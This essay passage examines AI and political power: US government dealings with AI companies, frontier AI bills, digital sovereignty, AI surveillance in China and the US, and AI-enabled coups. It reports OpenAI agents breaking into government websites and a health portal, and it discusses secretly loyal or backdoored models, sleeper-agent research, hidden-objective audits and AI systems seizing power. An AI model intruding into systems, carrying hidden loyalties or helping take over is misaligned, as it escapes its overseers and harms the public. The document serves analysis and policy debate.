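The Trump administration has used its power over AI companies unevenly. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court upheld the label on Anthropic, about 20 technology executives and investors had lunch at the White House and signed a commitment they called "morally binding". Trump also signed it. The guests included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google.

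In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, a critical account, Görgen (2026) writes that the commitment encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board. No public authority gets the reports or can punish a breach. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, mentioned "consequences" without saying what they would be.

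The signing followed a series of security failures. OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Outside researchers found the intrusions, which the company had not noticed. Another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox.

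The government blacklisted the company that tried to limit what it could do with the company's model, while the company whose agents got into government systems was invited to lunch. Trump did say that the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory issues, and a broken public promise can count as deception under American consumer law. But a government that can exclude a supplier within a week also had the power to require incident reports, and it chose not to.

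### The bills before Congress

Congress might use that power instead. Its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
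- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of them is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The states have moved faster. California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, and New York will require this from January 2027, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

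The companies can also influence whether such bills pass, and a state has little practical power over them if its lawmakers are afraid to use it. In 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

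The Anthropic dispute is a reason for Congress to write these laws carefully. A regulator with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to block a model because its maker has annoyed the president. Congress could reduce that risk by listing the dangers that justify blocking a model, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Without such limits, a law meant to restrain a few powerful companies might mainly strengthen whoever controls the government.

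### Digital sovereignty

Governments outside the United States have less say over American companies, so some are trying to depend on them less. They call their goal digital sovereignty, the ability to run public services without suppliers that a foreign government can command. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. That year the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

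By October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email system to open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and adapt. By December almost 80 per cent of its office computers outside the tax administration used the open-source package LibreOffice. The rest still needed Microsoft because specialised software relied on it. The state expected to save more than 15 million euros in licence fees in 2026, against a one-off cost of 9 million, so the change would pay for itself in under eight months. These are the government's own estimates, and they leave out the time staff spent learning new programs.

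A government that replaces a large company's software may later return to it, as Munich did. The city had moved about 15,000 computers to the open-source system Linux by 2013, but in 2017 its council voted to go back to Windows. Staff had complained about incompatible documents, and the political leadership had changed. Munich's engineers had shown that the city could replace Windows, but keeping Linux depended on political support lasting from one election to the next.

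Email and word processing are relatively easy to replace because their technology changes slowly and free alternatives have existed for decades. For sorting forms or summarising case files, a government could run an open-weight model in its own data centre, but the US government can stop Nvidia from exporting the chips. European providers hold only about 15 per cent of Europe's cloud market. For most countries, a realistic goal is to keep essential services going for a year or two after losing access to foreign suppliers, which is roughly how long a stock of chips and a downloaded model could sustain them.

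Digital sovereignty protects a government from foreign pressure but leaves people unprotected from their own government. China has replaced more foreign technology than almost any other country, yet this has given its citizens no more control over the systems. Microsoft was able to disable Unit 8200's services only because the unit was using a foreign company's cloud. An agency that owned its chips, models and data centres would have no supplier that could refuse to serve it.

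## Government surveillance and scoring with AI

The fourth premise is that whoever controls AI systems, such as a state that owns them or has suppliers that obey it, can use them to gain power over people. Surveillance is a good first test of this premise because governments already use AI to watch and score people, and economists have measured some of the effects.

### The falling cost of watching people

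The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16 million, but it could closely follow only a small part of the population. Cameras and wiretaps later made recording cheap, but people still had to look at the pictures and listen to the tapes, and AI can now do much of that work.

The cost of surveillance is roughly a setup cost plus a cost for each additional person watched, which is high when humans do the watching. If a government recorded ten minutes of phone calls a day from each of a million people, it would need nearly 21,000 listeners working eight hours a day to hear all of the roughly 167,000 hours of speech. At the $0.006 a minute that OpenAI charged for transcription in 2023, software could transcribe the calls for $60,000 a day, and a language model could then search the text for plans to strike or protest.

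When monitoring one more person costs almost nothing, the police can record everyone and decide later who is of interest.

Language models also reduce the expertise that surveillance requires. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that widely available models can classify text, map social networks and write code, and that state surveillance systems already use these capabilities. Users whose accounts were later banned had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media. They also had it draft promotional material describing how the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad.

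A state still needs people to act on the information, since software can't make arrests. But it may not need to arrest many people if the rest behave differently because they think they are being watched. Larry Ellison of Oracle looked forward to this effect.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether such surveillance works comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They took 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and found about 28,000 by police and other security bodies.

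Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as an economic boom, might have caused both, so the economists used the weather to predict unrest, because it affects whether people protest but has no obvious effect on what the police buy. A statistical procedure picked the combinations of 18 weather measures and same-day unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases. The published estimate is an increase of nearly 0.4 standard deviations, although the median was 0.24 when the economists repeated the procedure with a hundred different random splits of the data.

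It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble, which can make it look as if it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours protest has less effect in places that already own more facial recognition. In their basic estimate,

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is how many standard deviations a prefecture's stock of the technology is above the average. The effect is 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69 in one with a stock one standard deviation larger, which is a quarter less. This is a quarter of the weather's effect, and not a quarter of all unrest.

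Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. This fits the cost argument, since more images are of little use without a way to analyze them. Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs.

The suppliers also gained. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Roughly half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police work gave them large amounts of video to train their software on. Repression and innovation can therefore reinforce each other, as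 unrest leads governments to buy AI, their purchases help firms improve it, and better AI strengthens government control.

The study's weakest point is that purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, are not random. Prefectures with a lot of facial recognition may also have more informers or better-organised police. The economists checked for this in several ways and found, for example, that facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest. The main result is also only borderline statistically significant, as two of its four versions miss the usual 5 per cent standard. The data on unrest come from news reports. The economists argue that Chinese censors mostly tolerate reports of local unrest, but police who invest in surveillance may also be better at keeping reporters away.

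The study doesn't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, and protest there has not ended. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent. In 2022, protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. Surveillance may still prevent some protests while unpaid wages and seized land cause others. Carrozza and colleagues add that the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees and local officials to keep watch, so AI has strengthened an existing system of control without replacing it.

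### Exports of surveillance AI

A later study by the same economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), used 1,636 deals made between 2008 and 2021 to examine who buys this technology abroad. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. The study found no such pattern for mature democracies or for purchases from the United States.

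Among autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-average amount of surveillance technology from China in turbulent years, 1 in 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 in 23 of the others. The numbers are small, and Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the imports caused the difference. A ruler determined to keep power may buy weapons and rig elections as well as buy cameras, and any of these could hold back democracy.

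Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than other countries, averaging 18 deals each against 8.5, so owning it doesn't make a country a dictatorship. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* summarises a study that supports this conclusion. It covered 153 projects by the Chinese company Huawei between 2000 and 2017, mostly telecommunications equipment. In autocracies, the projects led to more digital surveillance, internet censorship and repression of people for what they posted online. They had none of these effects in democracies, which the study attributes to courts, legislatures, independent media and civil society.

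Many buyers fall between the two groups. *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (Shinn, 2026) summarises a report by the Institute of Development Studies that covers states as different as Mauritius, Senegal and Zimbabwe. China is by far the largest supplier of surveillance systems to African governments, and the report finds that these systems are discouraging citizens and journalists from speaking freely. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may matter most in such countries, because a government that never built China's network of human watchers can now buy some of the same surveillance capability ready-made. A later government may find the system hard to remove or too useful to give up.

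### China's social credit system

China has no national score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour and determines what they may do, although many people outside the country believe it does. Even specialists encourage this belief. Carrozza and colleagues, for example, describe a social credit system that "tracks behaviour across domains".

In China, "social credit" refers to several separate systems. Most of the government's effort goes into records of companies, such as whether they pay taxes and meet safety rules. The courts keep a blacklist of people who have failed to obey a judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford. People on it can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million plane ticket purchases. Some cities have tried giving residents points. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, people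 started with 1,000 and could gain more by volunteering or lose some for traffic offences. The best-known score, Sesame Credit, belongs to a private company, Ant Group, and mainly gives its users perks such as renting a bicycle without a deposit.

Very little of this requires AI. The court blacklist would work much the same with software from the 1990s. It can still be harsh, since it publishes debtors' names and punishes them in areas of life unrelated to the debt. In 2020 the central government told local authorities that penalties needed a basis in law, after some had started to punish minor misbehaviour such as jaywalking.

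Chinese citizens seem to like what they know of the social credit system. In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users, and 80 per cent approved of it while only 1 per cent disapproved. But most knew it from commercial schemes like Sesame Credit, and only 7 per cent thought they were in a local government scheme. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise the state, even in an anonymous survey.

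A later experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao suggests that ignorance explains part of the approval. When they told Chinese students that the state could use the system for repression, support fell significantly. Telling students that it helped maintain social order did not raise support. Many of the people who approved were judging a scheme that resembled a loyalty card, so high approval is weak evidence that people have accepted being scored by the state.

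### Merging government data in the United States

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how US federal agencies share information about individuals, and a 1976 law made tax returns confidential. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and give designated officials full access to unclassified records.

The official reason was to stop waste and fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud cost the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. An agency that checks its payments against a register of deaths can avoid making payments to people who have died.

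Immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses of shared data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received matches for about 47,000. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the tax authority had broken the law by handing over the addresses. A month later another judge allowed ICE to obtain basic details, including addresses, from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

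ICE also buys software to use such records. In April 2025 it gave the data company Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which helps officials choose whom to arrest and track who has left the country. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, that maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be current. Combining the records is mostly ordinary database work. AI matters more in tasks such as recognising faces, which ICE officers do in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

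Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told his staff that officers could treat a match in the app as definitive, even if the person had a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If that is right, the app comes close to governing in the sense used earlier, because officers can detain someone based on a match and disregard the best evidence against it.

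The Department of Homeland Security says data sharing is necessary to find people who are in the country illegally, particularly criminals. ICE's plans for ImmigrationOS prioritized violent criminals, gang members and people who had overstayed their visas. Palantir says that its customers own and control the data, that its software records who looks at what, and that it is not building a master database of Americans. These are reasonable answers to the fear that Palantir itself will spy on people, but they do less to address government spying, because a record of searches protects people only if someone independent reads it and can punish misuse.

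### Similar weaknesses in six countries

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) argues that AI systems can enable authoritarian practices under any kind of government. It defines these practices by six features, including weak accountability, safeguards that exist only for show, and repression of people before they have done anything. It traces six AI systems from first idea to current use.

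| System | Where | What it does | A weakness the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates | Police give vague reasons for searches |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for people on police watchlists | Operators have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommended targets to the Israeli military | Analysts spent about 20 seconds on a check |
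| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Combines data on residents for the police | Arbitrary signs of suspicion |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Police used it to detain protesters |

Several weaknesses recur across these systems. Sfera began as a fare payment system, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and had arrested some former protesters before public holidays as a precaution. In the United States, residents' associations and businesses that use Flock's cameras own the data they collect, and informal sharing with the police can let federal agencies get around state limits on such data. The Israeli military says that analysts check that every target complies with international law, but press investigations reported that they often checked only whether the person was male.

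The paper is less informative about how much the type of government matters. Its authors chose systems that already counted as surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and they looked for features that enable repression before features that prevent it. Six cases chosen this way can show that democracies have the same weaknesses as authoritarian governments, but not that those weaknesses lead to the same results. The table suggests that the results differ. Amsterdam tested its system, published the results and abandoned it when it performed worse than the existing method, while Moscow and Xinjiang expanded theirs.

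### How much accuracy matters

How well surveillance AI works depends on the task, though critics often object that it works less well than its makers claim. Matching a face against a short list of wanted people has become fairly reliable. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests as a result and counted ten false alerts. Eight of the false alerts involved black people.

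Predicting what someone will do is much harder, partly because the behaviour is rare. If 100 people in a city of a million are planning an attack, software that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly will find 99 of the plotters, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a hundred will be guilty. Such a list would be nearly useless to a police force that has to justify each arrest to a court.

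A government that does not mind detaining innocent people can use the same list effectively. According to Sania and colleagues, the IJOP has advanced systems for collecting data, but simple rules determined whom the police detained. Poor accuracy did not prevent mass detention in Xinjiang, and may have increased fear, since nobody could be sure which behaviour was safe. The objection therefore weakens the claim that these systems make people safer much more than the claim that they give governments power.

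### How far the law can control surveillance

A defender of these systems could reply that the law decides how governments use them, so people who fear repression should worry about courts and elections instead of cameras. The Huawei study and Amsterdam's decision support this argument. In 2020, a court in The Hague also stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

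But technology affects how well the law works. ICE received 47,000 matches from the tax authority long before a judge ruled against the transfer, and the ruling couldn't erase what officials had already learned. Merged databases and cameras also remain in place for whoever wins the next election, while the laws governing them can change in a week. A country with good courts that builds a system for watching everyone needs its courts to stay good for as long as the system exists. Some people accept that risk because they think wide surveillance could prevent a catastrophe.

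### The EU's ban on social scoring

The European Union has banned some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited social scoring, by companies as well as governments. The ban applies when an AI system evaluates people over a period of time on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to one of two kinds of bad treatment:

- treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from;
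- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to what the person did.

A welfare office would probably break the first rule if it used someone's social media posts to decide whether to investigate them for fraud. It could still use AI to check the income they declared on their application. The European Commission's guidelines also allow ordinary credit scoring, as long as the lender uses relevant financial information. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined.

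The ban would not cover much of what people fear. The act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably exclude a European copy of China's court blacklist and Robodebt's simple division. Other laws, such as those on data protection, might still apply. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China justifies the IJOP on security grounds, and a European government could try the same argument for a similar system.

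A separate rule bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, prevent terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Each use normally needs approval from a court or an independent authority, and member states must first pass a law allowing it. These rules limit when police may search, but they do little to weaken the cost argument, because a city that installs cameras for the permitted searches has already paid most of the cost of watching everyone.

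## Seizing power with the help of AI

A ruler who knows whom to arrest still needs people to make the arrests, and they can refuse. If AI could also do their work, the fourth premise, that control of AI systems can become power over people, would be much stronger. A small group might take over a state, or an elected leader might stay in office unlawfully, with almost no one else's cooperation. Researchers call this an AI-enabled power grab.

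### Why rulers have needed willing people

In 1741 the philosopher David Hume wrote that a sultan could drive his subjects like animals but still had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A recent example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, banned all political activity, including parliament's, and sent troops to the parliament building. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly while staff and citizens blocked their way. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it said parliament had been able to act so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police were passive.

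Dictators depend on other people too. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes removed 205 of them, while popular uprisings removed only 32.

AI could weaken two checks on a leader's power, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Generals, spies and senior officials can threaten a leader who relies on their work, but loyal AI systems could do that work instead. Ordinary people have had influence because states need their labour, military service and cooperation, which automation could also replace. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if AI lets one actor or a small group gain the power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest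 or reverse it.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

The most detailed argument that AI makes coups easier comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*. Tom Davidson works at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. It has three premises:

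1. Leaders could replace their staff and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
2. Someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves while the systems appear to serve everybody.
3. A few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Davidson and his co-authors think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

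The premise about loyal workforces matters most in the armed forces. Human soldiers may mutiny when they receive an unlawful order, but 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* notes that military AI might not provide this check. A plotter wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Loyal AI in the civil service could help a head of state watch and prosecute opponents, and AI could do the jobs of people who went on strike in protest. The new ruler could even replace the coup's supporters, which should make them hesitate to join.

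Armed forces usually adopt new equipment slowly, and officers have good reason to distrust a weapon they can't override. Davidson and colleagues expect this caution but think competition between states could overcome it. The war in Ukraine suggests they are right that adoption can be fast. Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year by 2024, less than three years after the full-scale invasion, although people still piloted most of them. Drones also need people to arm, charge and repair them, and until machines can do that, a plotter will depend on ground crews who might refuse.

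Slow adoption of autonomous units across the army is only partly reassuring, because the first few could be enough to seize power if they are near the capital and answer to one person. A government could reduce this danger by dividing command of such units between several officers, much as some states require two people to launch a nuclear missile.

### Hidden loyalties

AI systems with a hidden loyalty would draw no objections, because they would seem to serve the law and the public until they were used to seize power. By contrast, if a president openly ordered drones that obeyed only the president, the legislature and the courts could object. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk of hidden loyalties comes from leaders inside AI projects, particularly once AI has replaced most of the projects' employees. AI systems already help to build their successors, so one compromised generation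 might pass its loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that an army buys. The report on AI-enabled coups ends with a fictional example in which the director of a US government AI project spreads a hidden loyalty this way, and combat robots surround the White House.

Some evidence suggests that developers can hide a model's behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a hidden harmful behaviour into models, and standard safety training failed to remove it. But that behaviour was simple, and it would be much harder to create a loyalty that guides a long plan, survives several generations of models and is never revealed by accident. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

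Insiders are another obstacle, because training a frontier model takes hundreds of people, any of whom might notice something odd and report it. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had this power because OpenAI could not build models without them, and they could have used it against him instead. Insiders will therefore probably remain a check until AI does most of the research, which is also when a hidden loyalty would be most dangerous.

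Outsiders might also try to make an AI model secretly loyal to them. A reader of the summary of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a hacker who altered a model's instructions or training code could get the same result as a disloyal executive. Strong computer security helps against both hackers and executives if it also limits what executives can change.

Another point raised in the same discussion was that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them. They could hardly ask people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plan. An AI system with aims of its own could then keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but many coup leaders are probably not cautious.

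### How a lead of a few months could grow

The premise about exclusive access seems weak today because the leading companies are so close. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. Cotra argues that a gap of that size could matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

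A calculation shows why. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better training algorithms make the same computing power about three times as effective each year, and that improvements made after the initial training add another factor of three. Together they multiply effectiveness by about nine. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of chips, and that software progress accelerates at each company when it builds a model good enough to do most of the research. If one company gets there L years before the other, and progress then becomes s times as fast, its advantage by the time the other catches up to that point will be

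gap = 9^(s × L)

With a three-month lead (L = 0.25) and no acceleration, the leader gets 1.7 times as much out of each chip. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the leader makes two and a half years' worth of progress in those three months and gets 9^2.5, or 243, times as much out of each chip.

| Speed of software progress | Gap from a one-month lead | Gap from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
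| As now | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Twice as fast | 1.4 times | 3 times |
| Five times as fast | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Ten times as fast | 6.2 times | 243 times |

For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew about ten-million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019, which was barely coherent, and GPT-4 in 2023. Three successive 243-fold increases would multiply it slightly more, by about 14 million.

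In Cotra's scenario, such a gap could give a company power in two ways. The company might sell its AI to the government, whose police and army would come to rely on it because nothing else could defend against AI that strong. If the model were loyal to the company, the state would in effect be employing double agents. Alternatively, the company might keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

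### Whether rivals and governments could respond

Nobody knows s, the factor by which AI would speed up research, and the result depends heavily on it. AI can generate ideas for experiments very quickly, but the experiments need chips, which are limited, and improvements may get harder to find. If research only doubled in speed, a three-month lead would produce a threefold gap, which rivals could probably tolerate. Leaks would also help rivals, since employees change jobs and companies study one another's products. Even with a tenfold acceleration, cutting a three-month lead to one month would reduce the gap from 243-fold to about sixfold.

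A lead in software would not immediately give a company a lead in weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A company might therefore become very good at hacking long before it could build large numbers of new drones. This is only partly reassuring, because Davidson and colleagues also consider a plot in which the conspirators hack into autonomous weapons a state already owns.

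Governments are likely to notice a company that is becoming this powerful, and they can send in the police. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a government can turn against a supplier. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch added that nationalisation would create its own risks, since the executive branch might then decide the goals of the most powerful models.

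Speed could still make it hard for a government to respond well. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that it would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. The paper cites Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A government also has to know that something is happening, and it can't rely on the company to tell it. Görgen recounts that OpenAI did not even notice its own agents' intrusions into government websites.

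Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers a project led by the government from the start to a private one, because corporate boards are not designed to govern political power and a chief executive might outwit or collude with them. But the fictional coup in *AI-enabled coups* begins with a government-led project. A national project would replace several competing companies with a single developer, so its safety would depend on how many people had to agree before anyone could use or change its models.

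### Forethought's estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter by an author writing as nonplus, gives a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

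More than half of the risk comes from routes in which a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. The routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to overcome its own government.

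The numbers come from one person, nonplus, who combined gut estimates of the totals with a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates, and who says that the ranges are wide. A model like this can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, but it doesn't add evidence for them. There are also no past cases to check the model against.

The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gave the first a 60 per cent chance, and the second a 50 per cent chance if the first happened, would put the overall probability at about 7 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23). The remaining 93 per cent would include many bad outcomes, such as rule by a party elite of several hundred people or by AI systems that nobody controls.

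Policy should not depend on whether the figure is 23 per cent or, say, 15. The ranking of the routes deserves more weight because it rests on an argument that anyone can check. A chief executive who wants to rule a country has to defeat its government, while a president already commands the army and the police. If that is right, restraining only companies would leave most of the danger unaddressed.

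### Training AI to obey the law

One of Cotra's two proposals is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, similarly argues that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that AI systems could follow the law and company rules and also report suspicious activity to several powerful people, so that a balance of power would be in place before events sped up.

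Yoon's order is a useful test of such a system. The South Korean constitution allows martial law to restrict the courts and the government, but it doesn't mention suspending parliament, and it requires the president to end martial law if parliament votes to end it. A law-following drone should therefore have refused to keep members of parliament out of the building. But the drone would have had only minutes to decide, while the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on the case. In less clear cases even judges disagree, as the American courts did over Anthropic.

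The proposal works best against a company's leader, who can't change the law, and less well against a head of government who can. In March 1933 the German parliament, with many opposition deputies under arrest or in hiding, gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself. An AI system that accepted those laws as valid would have enforced whatever the cabinet decided next.

### Training AI to refuse illegitimate seizures of power

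In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The company wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the person is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude must never help with the most extreme attempts to seize power.

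This is a direct attempt to replace the check that human helpers provide. However, soldiers decide individually, and some will probably stall, whereas copies of Claude will tend to make the same decision. They might all refuse if the training works, but they might all obey if it fails or if someone deceives the model about what is going on.

Whoever controls the model's files can also retrain it. Anthropic does not want Claude to undermine human oversight, because current models may have flawed values that people need to correct. A model that resisted every attempt to change it could protect the public from a corrupt executive, but it would also keep any mistake its makers had trained into it. A model's refusal to help seize power therefore protects people only if no single person at the company can order the retraining. Another gap is that the constitution covers only general-access models,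 and an army may well buy a specialised one.

Developers sometimes train versions of a model that never refuse a request, for example to test what the model could do in the wrong hands. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader asked why companies need such versions. Another participant agreed that companies could probably do without them in ordinary work, make one only when a test requires it, and delete it afterwards. This precaution looks easy to take, and without it, someone plotting a coup from inside the company would have a fully obedient model ready to use.

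### Selling every model used internally

Cotra also proposes requiring AI companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. Rivals could then use the leader's newest model to speed up their own research, and the period in which only one company benefits would shrink towards zero. Governments, auditors and journalists would also know what the best models can do without having to rely on the companies' claims.

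If the law required an AI company to sell its models, the company would still own more chips than its customers, so it could run many more copies. It could also set a price that almost nobody could pay, unless the law regulated prices too. Selling a model with a hidden loyalty would not remove that loyalty, and might spread it to more institutions.

The most serious objection is that the strongest models may be dangerous in the wrong hands. A model that can find weaknesses in important software would be as useful to criminals as to the people trying to repair it, so a company may have good reason to give defenders access a few months early. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that some risks are reasons to restrict access to frontier models, while concentrated power is a reason to widen it. A company could compromise by selling its newest models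 first to a wide group of vetted buyers, including competitors, other democracies and independent researchers. That would weaken Cotra's remedy less than secrecy would, provided that neither the company nor the president could choose the buyers alone.

Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but notes that a tighter race would leave each less time to make its AI safe, and that such a balance is hard to engineer. Another of her readers suggested preventing AI from matching human researchers. That would deal with the cause, but every leading country would have to agree, or the lead would pass to whichever country refused.

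### Outside audits

Both of Cotra's proposals need a third party to check that companies comply. An auditor would have to find out which models a company uses internally, who can change them, and whether the models are loyal to anyone in particular.

Auditors can find a model's hidden aim, at least in easy cases. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its internal workings or training data. The objective was much simpler than a political loyalty, and the teams knew there was something to find, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often auditors would catch a determined and well-equipped plotter. It does suggest that auditors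 need far more access than companies give their customers.

Audits would also work better if they started early. If a company's models were hundreds of times as effective as anyone else's, auditors might have no independent tools good enough to examine them. Regular audits from now on would at least give auditors a record of earlier models and of who approved each change.

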